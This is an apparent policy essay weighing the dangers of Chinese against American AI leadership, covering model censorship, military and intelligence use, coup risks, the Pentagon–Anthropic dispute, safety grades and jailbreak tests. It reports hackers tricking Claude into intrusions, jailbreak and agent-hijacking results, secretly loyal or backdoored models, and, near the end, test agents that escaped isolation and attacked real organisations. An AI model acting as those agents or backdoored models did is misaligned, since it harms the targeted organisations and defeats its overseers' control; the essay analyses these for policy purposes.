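In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals reflected more than general caution. They gave ten models requests that differed only in whether they concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. Their refusals also depended more on whether a request would help people organise than on whether it attacked the government, and they often refused to help with peaceful pro-government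 rallies.

Studies of Chinese social media had found the same priorities among human censors. Beijing can learn something useful from a complaint about a corrupt mayor, whereas people who gather even to praise the government learn how to organise. The models were clumsier than the censors and also refused some plain criticism that would not have helped anyone to organise. The strictest models were not the hardest to trick. Liu and colleagues can't tell whether regulation, training data or the companies' own caution produced this behaviour. Comparisons of total refusal rates also depended heavily on which models they included, so the experiments with matched requests are better evidence.

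Users who get a refusal at least know that something is missing. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for answers that are fluent but slanted, such as one describing the man who blocked the tanks in 1989 as a scene from a military parade. They collected 21,708 answers from nine small models that can interpret pictures, seven of them Chinese. Two American language models judged the answers, and on a sample of 200 they agreed with the majority of three human experts about 89% of the time.

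Chinese models gave the government's version 1.6 to 3.2 times as often as the others did, depending on the judge. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen, refusals fell while slanted answers became more common. The newer Qwen models were also slightly larger and one had a different design, so censorship rules may not explain the whole change. Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of a slanted answer in every model, including those from the American company Meta and the French company Mistral. Some of the slant therefore probably comes from the Chinese text that all developers train on.

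If the world came to rely on Chinese models, many people would get a distorted account of Tibet, Taiwan or Tiananmen without noticing. Every copy of the released weights would contain the same restrictions, although skilled users could try to train them out. This distortion would harm free speech, but much less than a police state would, and people can avoid it as long as other models are available.

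### Weapons and spies

A Chinese lead could do more direct harm to the West through the People's Liberation Army (PLA). PLA strategists hope that spreading AI through the armed forces, which they call "intelligentization", will let them catch up with the American military and then pass it. Anthropic reports that the PLA is already buying commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. Anthropic expects a government to be able to field a new ability within weeks. The purchases show what the PLA wants but not how well the systems work, and the American military buys from American labs for similar reasons. Steering a swarm in a trial is also much easier than keeping thousands of drones working while an enemy jams them.

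China could become more dangerous without having the best models. Tarun Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that China's manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's, and that its shipyards have over 200 times the capacity. He worries that China could be better placed than America to turn powerful AI into weapons. If China were six months behind on models but could build drones and ships much faster, it might be a bigger military threat than if it had a narrow lead on models but left its factories idle.

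In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude Code tool to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms and government agencies. It believed with high confidence that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. They broke into a small number of the organisations. The hackers told Claude that it was carrying out defensive tests for a security company. By Anthropic's estimate, AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for only a few decisions in each attack. Claude also invented some login details and presented public information as secret.

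Most of what outsiders know about the campaign comes from Anthropic. If its account is right, Chinese spies were already using an American frontier model, so an American lead did not deny them the ability. The lead still helped, because the hackers were using Anthropic's service and the company could notice them, close their accounts and warn the victims. If they had run an equally good Chinese model on their own computers, they could have carried on unseen. A spy agency would benefit even more from having the best model first, because it could find weaknesses in foreign networks before the defenders had a comparable tool to find them.

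Even a short lead might matter if it tempted Beijing to start a war. *AI Race*, an essay Prasad and Welch wrote during the 2023 debate over pausing AI, compares AI with the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, in which neither country could win for good and each feared falling behind at any moment. If China caught up with or overtook America but did not expect to stay there, Xi Jinping might decide to move against Taiwan while he could. Prasad and Welch use the historian Nick Mulder's phrase "temporal claustrophobia" for the feeling that a chance is about to disappear.

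Prasad and Welch's historical examples also support the opposite worry, that a widening American lead in AI could push China towards war over Taiwan, where most of the world's best AI chips are made. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders expected to become more dependent on America each year. Leaders who see themselves falling steadily behind can feel the same pressure to act now. Prasad and Welch treat a bigger American lead as a deterrent, and it may well be one, but their theory doesn't show which danger is greater.

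### Does repression at home mean domination abroad?

Most of the evidence so far is about how the CCP treats people it already rules. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to Amodei, calls it strange that he fears a Chinese lead so much that he wants his company to help arm the United States, yet accepts that the Chinese are the people most likely to suffer from the CCP's AI. A government can be brutal at home because it fears its own people, without wanting to rule other countries.

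Chhabra thinks the CCP's aims extend beyond China. He told the senators that it wants "run-the-table dominance" of the most important technologies and supply chains. As evidence he cited "dual circulation", a Chinese economic strategy that he described as making China independent of foreign supplies and other countries dependent on China. He also pointed to Xi's talk of opportunities in "changes that have not been seen in a hundred years".

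The same policy looks defensive given that Washington can cut off China's supply of advanced chips and has done so. A country in that position would want to make its own chips and to have a threat of its own, such as restricting rare earths. Anthropic notes that Beijing's big programmes for making its own chips began years before the American export controls. That timing counts against a purely defensive reading, but China could have seen that it was vulnerable before the controls were imposed.

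China's record abroad also supports both readings. China has not fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, while the United States has fought several. But it has built military bases on artificial islands in the South China Sea, rejected an international tribunal's ruling against its claims, and refused to rule out taking Taiwan by force. This looks like a state that wants to control its own region and is willing to bully its neighbours. It doesn't tell us much about what China would do if it could dominate everybody. Ambitions can grow with power, and a government with no elections or courts to answer to could change its aims without anyone's consent. People in Taiwan and the Philippines have good reason to fear a Chinese lead whatever Beijing plans for the rest of the world, but the case that Europeans or Americans should expect Chinese rule is much weaker.

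### How much worse, and compared with what?

In the worst case, a Chinese lead in AI would give the CCP lasting control of the world. Some people who care about the very long-term future think life under it might be fairly good for most people. Very advanced AI could make everyone rich and might even make central planning work, and a government that nobody could overthrow would have less reason to punish speech. The study of police purchases gives some reason to doubt that repression would ease, because Chinese police responded to unrest by investing in more control. Dictatorships that felt secure in the past have rarely relaxed much, and even if this one did, the freedom to complain would be worth less if complaints couldn't change anything.

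The more serious objection is that such a world would stop improving. People used to accept slavery and the subjection of women, and they changed their minds because others could argue with them. Our descendants may think we are just as wrong about something, perhaps animals or conscious machines. A world run by a small group of party leaders would be less likely to discover such mistakes. This is a criticism of one-party rule, not of Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and is a lively democracy.

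Whether this makes a Chinese-led future nearly as bad as a catastrophe depends on how much better than "fairly good" the future could get. Let the best possible future be worth 1 and a catastrophe that kills everyone be worth 0. Let a decent but stagnant future be worth m. Say that the world reaches the best future with probability a if America leads and with probability c if China does, and otherwise ends up with the decent one. The loss from Chinese leadership, as a share of the loss from the catastrophe, is then

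D / L = (a − c)(1 − m) / (a + (1 − a)m)

D and L are the two losses from the earlier test of whether hurrying is worthwhile. In that test's example, hurrying was worthwhile only if a Chinese lead was more than 20% as bad as the catastrophe. The values below are invented to show how the answer can change.

| Value of a decent future (m) | Chance of the best future if America leads (a) | Chance if China leads (c) | Chinese leadership as a share of the catastrophe (D / L) |
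|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 10% | 78% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 40% | just under 20% |

The first two rows describe the same two countries. Someone who thinks a rich and stable dictatorship would be nearly as good as anything humanity could achieve should worry far more about the catastrophe, but someone who thinks the best future would be a hundred times better than that dictatorship should fear it almost as much as extinction. Many people would put m below zero, because they value liberty for its own sake or think a permanent police state could be worse than no future at all. For them, stopping the CCP could be worth a very large risk.

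In the third row, the loss from Chinese leadership is much smaller because America's chances are only slightly better than China's. Numbers like these fit the view that American AI will enrich and empower a small elite. The table also uses the same probability of catastrophe whichever country leads. Some people think the CCP would be more careful with AI that might escape control, if only because it hates to lose power. If they are right, the gap shrinks further or reverses.

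All three rows are about China controlling the world's future, which is much more than having better models for a year or two. If a Chinese lead had a one-in-ten chance of turning into that kind of control, and did no other harm, the 78% in the second row would fall to about 8%, well below the 20% at which hurrying becomes worthwhile.

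## How much of a threat is American AI in American hands?

The danger from AI depends on what the people who control it can do as well as on what they want. Americans have the best models and most of the chips, so at present they have the most power to misuse, though that doesn't make them more likely than the CCP to misuse it. To take control of the world through AI, the CCP would need a lead that it doesn't have.

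Surveillance doesn't require the newest model in either China or America, but an American president or chief executive who wanted to seize power might need AI that nobody else could match.

### How AI could help someone seize power

Coup plotters, like dictators, need soldiers and officials to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could replace these people, even in an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI companies. They mean AI that is better than the top human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, which is well beyond what any company sells today.

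A head of state could use AI to seize power fairly openly. As drones and AI systems replace soldiers and civil servants, he could insist that these systems obey him personally, perhaps on the grounds that a military needs a clear chain of command. American soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly illegal orders, but an AI system will refuse them only if somebody has trained it to.

A company's leaders would probably have to hide what they were doing. They could train a model to be secretly loyal to them but behave normally in tests. If that model then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and the government might eventually install one of those successors in its weapons. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic showed that part of this is possible. They trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, and the usual safety training did not remove the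 behavior.

Loyalty to one person can also arise without anyone planning it. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before it answered controversial questions. There is no evidence that xAI intended this behavior, and it changed the model's instructions to stop it. In the same month the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

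Plotters might not need loyal AI in the army if they alone had access to the most capable models. They could use huge numbers of copies to hack military systems or design new weapons, with no human staff to raise the alarm. Davidson and colleagues point out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, because the rest of the army didn't intervene.

This is still a forecast, and several things could stop it from coming true. Armed forces may be slow to hand weapons to software, and a plotter would need engineers, who might reveal the plot. Davidson and colleagues propose defences such as training AI to refuse to help with coups, letting outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the best systems. None of these defences requires slowing research, but they take time, and some of the people who would have to adopt them are possible plotters.

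### Why a wide lead makes it easier

If five companies have equally good AI, the government can use one company's model to look for hidden loyalties in another's, and no single company can overpower everyone else. But if one company or government project is far ahead, nobody else has the tools to detect a plot or resist it. The risk therefore depends on how far ahead one project is of all others, including other American ones. A large American lead over China would be much less dangerous to Americans if several rival companies shared it.

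People who want a large lead often want to put the best researchers and chips into one national project. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that such a project would probably undermine the democracy it was meant to defend. An AI system strong enough to dominate other states would give the people who controlled it similar power at home. A race would also push the project to move fast and in secret, leaving the public little say. Their argument, like the strong case for racing, assumes that AI could give a country a decisive military advantage, so doubts about that advantage weaken both.

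This danger changes the earlier test of whether hurrying is worthwhile. Let t be the amount by which hurrying raises the chance that someone seizes power in America, and suppose an American dictatorship would be as bad as a Chinese lead. Hurrying then pays only if

(s − t) × D > r × L

As before, s is how much hurrying reduces the chance of a Chinese lead, r is how much it raises the chance of a catastrophic accident, and D and L are the harms the lead and the accident would do. If t is two percentage points in the earlier example, hurrying is worthwhile only if a Chinese lead would be more than a third as bad as the accident, up from a fifth. If t is five points or more, hurrying can't be worthwhile, however bad a Chinese lead would be.

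Nobody knows what t is. But a person who thinks AI could make the CCP impossible to overthrow can't easily set t at zero, because the same AI could also make an American ruler impossible to overthrow.

### What the armed forces do with it

The American armed forces already use commercial AI in war. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes a court order saying the Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024. In February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the military had used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. During the conflict with Iran that followed, the military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" and said people made the final decisions, according to Fox News.

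Outsiders can't easily tell how much those people decide. An officer with an hour to study one proposed target is making a real decision, but one with hundreds to approve may be doing little more than signing. The fact that AI was used also doesn't show whether it made the operations more or less harmful.

Chinese officials mostly describe American AI as a weapon for spying and a way to hold other countries back. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software flaws on a large scale and carry out complex hacking. He called the abilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure and accused foreign spy agencies of using AI to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information. He also accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation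 elsewhere, and the Commerce Ministry accused Washington of seeking a monopoly, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

Chen runs China's main civilian spy agency, so he is not neutral. He complained partly that hostile people could use AI against China's "political, institutional, and ideological security", which largely means the Party's hold on power. A Chinese dissident might welcome such use. But Anthropic expressed the same fear about infrastructure as Chen did when it asked readers to imagine the CCP getting Claude Mythos first. The Americans have better models, and a Chinese power company has as much reason to worry about American hackers as an American one has to worry about Chinese hackers.

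### Immigration and surveillance at home

Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department had started using AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for Hamas, so that it could cancel their visas. In April, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agreed to pay the software company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officials choose whom to deport and track who has left. In June, the news site 404 Media revealed that immigration officers were using a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to identify people by pointing a camera at their faces.

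These tools resemble the ones that Chinese police bought in the 2010s. The American legal setting is different, since the people affected can go to court and reporters can write about the tools. But foreigners can't vote and can lose their visas for doing things that are legal for citizens. A face-scanning app also scans citizens, because it has to scan people to find out whether they are citizens.

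American law leaves a lot of room for surveillance. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get long-term records of a person's location from a phone company, but agencies have often bought similar data from brokers without a warrant. This mattered less when analysts had to go through the records by hand. AI could combine location, purchases and social media posts into a profile of almost everyone in the country, and much of that might be lawful. This kind of surveillance was one of the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow.

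### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The dispute over those uses is the best-documented case of an American AI company trying to limit how its own government uses its AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the undisputed facts. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model or stop it by technical means, so it had to rely on the Pentagon to keep to the contract.

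In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on surveillance and on killing without human supervision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people unsupervised and that surveillance law hadn't anticipated AI. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

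Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two different laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic immediately after declaring it a risk, and told the company "we are very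 close here".

On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law, which covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse some tasks was manipulation in this sense, whatever Anthropic's motives, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that his reading would let the government label any contractor a risk for enforcing restrictions that officials dislike, even lawful ones applied in good faith.

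The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the judges in Washington said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law, and upheld only the Pentagon's power to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. A contract dispute is a good enough reason to stop buying from a company, but it doesn't explain why a firm that makes army uniforms should have to stop using Claude for its accounts. Lin's finding of retaliation is much more convincing when applied to that wider ban.

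On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that the court would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon's own exclusion of Claude stands.

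The Pentagon has a serious argument on its side. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's agenda, argues against Lin's decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He says a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks the Pentagon can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses of its product. Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president, and anyone worried about company bosses seizing power should not want them to have a veto over the armed forces.

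Anthropic had no such veto, though, since it couldn't enforce its terms and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. An "all lawful uses" standard also protects people only as far as the law does. If Congress banned AI-assisted mass surveillance of Americans and required human control of lethal weapons, a company would have much less reason to write these rules itself. Until then, either an unelected company sets the limits or officials work under limits they can largely interpret for themselves.

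### A few companies and not much law

Only a few companies could impose such limits, and they are very powerful. Anthropic's valuation has reportedly risen above $900 billion since the Pentagon excluded it. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so its other shareholders can't remove him. A handful of executives decide which models to train, who may use them and which to keep inside the company.

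Ordinary laws against fraud, hacking and monopoly apply to American AI companies, but Congress has passed no general law on the safety of frontier models. California passed one, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for companies of this size. The law doesn't require developers to let an outsider check their models for hidden loyalties.

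Companies can also abandon their own limits. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns. Within hours of the ban on Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. It said the deal also ruled out mass domestic surveillance, and it tightened the wording a few days later after criticism. Competition therefore let the Pentagon replace a company that refused its terms, although public pressure seems to have limited how much OpenAI would concede.

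### How well the checks work

American courts have stopped some abuses but let others continue for a long time. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* reports that after Lin issued a preliminary order in March 2026, the administration complied and let agencies go on using Claude. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreign students and academics for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. By then officers had held some of them for weeks, and others had presumably decided to keep quiet. Judges are particularly reluctant to interfere in war. The appeals court refused Anthropic emergency relief in April partly because it didn't want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

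Reporters and whistleblowers can tell the public about a programme but can't stop it. Charles Borges, the chief data officer of the Social Security Administration, complained in August 2025 that staff from Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, had copied records on more than 300 million people to a poorly supervised cloud server. The agency denied that anyone had compromised the data. Borges left within days, saying the agency had made his job impossible. The Supreme Court had already allowed DOGE to see the agency's records while a lawsuit over that access continued. A government that wanted to use AI to build a file on everyone would need records like these.

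Employees of AI companies also have some power, because the companies compete to hire them. OpenAI and Google staff, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, even though their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. Former military leaders, 149 former judges and the main technology trade associations also supported the company.

Some of these checks are getting weaker. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing inside federal agencies. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors. Also in January 2025, Trump removed three members of the board that reviews counterterrorism surveillance, leaving it too few members to function normally. In October 2026, 17 former national security officials from administrations of both parties warned that the Anthropic ruling would let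 any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor". They also expect the ruling to discourage developers from building in safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

The usual reply is that even weakened American checks are far stronger than China's, which is clearly true at present. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Days later the authorities halted the stock market flotation of his payments company, Ant. It would have been the largest flotation in history. Ma disappeared from public view for about three months, and he had no realistic way to challenge the decision in an independent court. By contrast, Amodei defied the president, sued his government, won one case, and kept publishing essays about the dangers of AI in American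 hands while his company grew. An AI company that refused to help China's security services would be very unlikely to get a public hearing, let alone win.

This advantage is worth much less to foreigners. Anthropic's terms protected only Americans from mass surveillance, and the constitutional limits on searches generally don't protect foreigners abroad. An Iranian or a Venezuelan can't vote for Congress and has little hope of suing the Pentagon. Citizens of allied countries that rely on American AI can't vote for Congress either, though their governments have more influence in Washington.

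AI could weaken the protection that courts and elections give Americans. Courts depend on officials to carry out their rulings, and elections depend on the loser agreeing to leave. In January 2021 Trump pressed Vice-President Mike Pence not to certify his election defeat, and Pence refused. If AI systems replace many of the people who might refuse such a demand, and those systems obey whoever is in office, America could keep its courts and elections and still lose much of that protection.

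## Whose AI is more likely to cause an accident or escape control?

Dictators and coup plotters need AI that obeys them, but AI can also do great damage that nobody in charge wants, if it escapes control or an outsider persuades it to help with a crime. American labs take more of the precautions that safety experts recommend. But their agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) caused most of the serious incidents that companies disclosed in 2026.

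### What the labs do before release

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and asked seven outside experts, one of them based in Beijing, to grade the companies in six areas. The table shows the American and Chinese companies' overall grades and their grades in three of those areas.

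| Company | Country | Overall | Testing for risks | Safety framework | Plans for controlling far more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | US | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | F | F |

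The ninth company, Mistral of France, came last. Z.ai and Alibaba both finished ahead of xAI, so a company's country doesn't settle its grade.

A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. All five American companies have published one, but none of the three Chinese companies has. The experts gave Z.ai and Alibaba a little credit for having dedicated safety teams, and found no evidence of a meaningful one at xAI. ByteDance, which the index doesn't cover, had a new safety department by October, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI risk.

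Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models for skills such as hacking, let outsiders test them and pay people who find faults. The Chinese companies gave the experts almost nothing to grade. Anthropic reports that in 2025 only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

American practice has large gaps too. None of the nine companies had run controlled trials to measure how much its flagship model would help a person do harm, and almost none let a genuinely independent body check its safety tests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's safety advisers.

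The grades probably exaggerate how much more careful American companies are. The experts worked mainly from what companies publish, and the Future of Life Institute admits that it can't easily tell a secretive company from a careless one. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer its questionnaire. The institute gave the experts a summary of Chinese regulation so that they wouldn't mark companies down just for not following Western disclosure habits. The index also leaves out Moonshot, which makes China's strongest model. Still, the public can't put much trust in precautions that nobody outside the company can read about.

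Chinese labs face some outside evaluation. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invites companies to register for its safety assessments. When Z.ai and MiniMax went public, their filings gave outsiders a new view of how they talk about safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25*. Concordia AI also tests frontier models. In May 2026 it found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, its measures of risk had risen severalfold.

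### How easily the models help with harm

In the best-known test, from September 2025, CAISI, the American government's testing centre, gave models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, which is a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, while American reference models complied with 8%.

CAISI tested whether malicious instructions could divert AI agents in a simulated environment. Agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it examined, were 12 times as likely to obey those instructions as agents using the American models in the evaluation (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). Agents that obeyed sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and passed on login details.

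The Commerce Department was not neutral about these results. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced them as a comparison of American and "adversary AI" and said they proved that American AI dominates. The comparison was also slightly uneven. CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own computers, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains, so the test excluded any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own service. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed models, which outsiders can use only through a company's service. The test was therefore a fair guide to what a criminal could do with a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's model, but a poorer one to what he could do through DeepSeek's app.

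Even 8% may not be very safe if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each new attempt at a request had an independent 8% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in n attempts would then be

1 − 0.92ⁿ

which is 57% after ten attempts and 92% after 30. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that has refused a request once is likely to refuse a similar one. But the sum shows why it matters whether a company can see repeated attempts and cut them off.

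Researchers outside government had also found DeepSeek's safeguards to be weak. In early 2025, a team from Cisco, which sells security products, and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek's original R1, and it failed to block any of them, Fortune (2025) reported. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found similar weaknesses in DeepSeek V4 Pro over a year later. Attackers with little skill got past its safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts, in areas that included cyberattacks, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. A public jailbreak written for the previous model still worked unchanged.

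Z.ai has done better. In July 2026 CAISI gave its GLM-5.2 model 30 openly malicious hacking requests, then repeated them with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of 31 public methods for hijacking agents worked on it. When CAISI used software to search for new hijacking attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

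GLM-5.2's safeguards were much weaker when a request didn't sound criminal. CAISI gave it ten tasks that required building working attacks on software, without stating a malicious purpose, and it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether those answers were correct. Moonshot's safeguards for Kimi K3 also failed to stop it from attempting cyberattacks when UK AISI and CAISI tested it later in July. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure what those models could do, so that test doesn't compare the two countries' safeguards.

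Some Chinese researchers have reached similar conclusions. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. American labs are still ahead on preventing misuse, but DeepSeek and Z.ai differ so much on this that "Chinese models are unsafe" is too crude a summary.

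### What open weights add

A company that keeps a model on its own computers can use separate programs to check requests and answers, and can fix weaknesses once it learns about them. These defences do not protect a model that somebody has downloaded. Whoever downloads it can also remove its safeguards, so CAISI regards its tests with jailbreak prompts as only a lower limit on how easily people can misuse an open-weight model.

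Nobody can recall the copies, either. UK AISI calls the risk of misuse from releasing models with dangerous abilities "persistent and irreversible".

The danger a release adds depends on what people could already do. A slightly better chatbot adds little if anyone can already download one nearly as good, but the first open model that could break into most company networks would add a great deal. Kimi K3 is some way short of that, but UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended business systems by itself once given initial access. They tested it on a simulated network with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Moonshot has since released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

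American companies also release weights. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts that many Chinese labs built their first models on Meta's Llama, and OpenAI has released an open-weight model, gpt-oss. But Chinese companies now dominate open models, according to Chan's *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*. A criminal looking for the best model to download would probably choose a Chinese one.

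Beijing seems comfortable with open-weight releases so far. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable, and notes that open models have won China users and possibly goodwill abroad. In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi Jinping urged his audience to encourage open source and also warned about AI's advance, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Chinese labs are becoming somewhat more careful. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, and Moonshot has curbed Kimi's help with cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI.

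Developers can be open without releasing everything. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that they open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can deal with its risks. That standard would apply equally to Meta and Moonshot. It would also have to account for the benefits of open models, which defenders use too. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off an attack by OpenAI's agents, The Decoder reports.

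### The agents that got out

That attack took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. The research group METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible.

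At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests the company had set up incorrectly. Some of the tests dated back to April. Malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported a fourth hacking incident at Anthropic in September.

OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. The Associated Press reported that the company paused training of its latest models within hours.

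China has had at least one incident of this kind. The Future of Life Institute records that an Alibaba agent acted without permission, and the institute's experts thought Alibaba had handled it properly. No Chinese company has disclosed an incident nearly as serious as the attack on Hugging Face.

### Worse practice, greater ability or more openness?

The number of incidents that the public hears about depends on three things. Let N be how many times a country's labs run agents capable of doing serious damage, p the chance that a run goes badly wrong, and d the chance that an incident becomes public. Then

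disclosed incidents = N × p × d

Suppose American labs run ten times as many such agents as Chinese labs, and the public learns of half the American incidents but only a tenth of the Chinese ones. If agents in both countries go wrong equally often, the public will hear about 50 American incidents for every Chinese one. These figures are invented, but they show that almost all known incidents could be American even if American labs were as careful as Chinese labs, or more careful.

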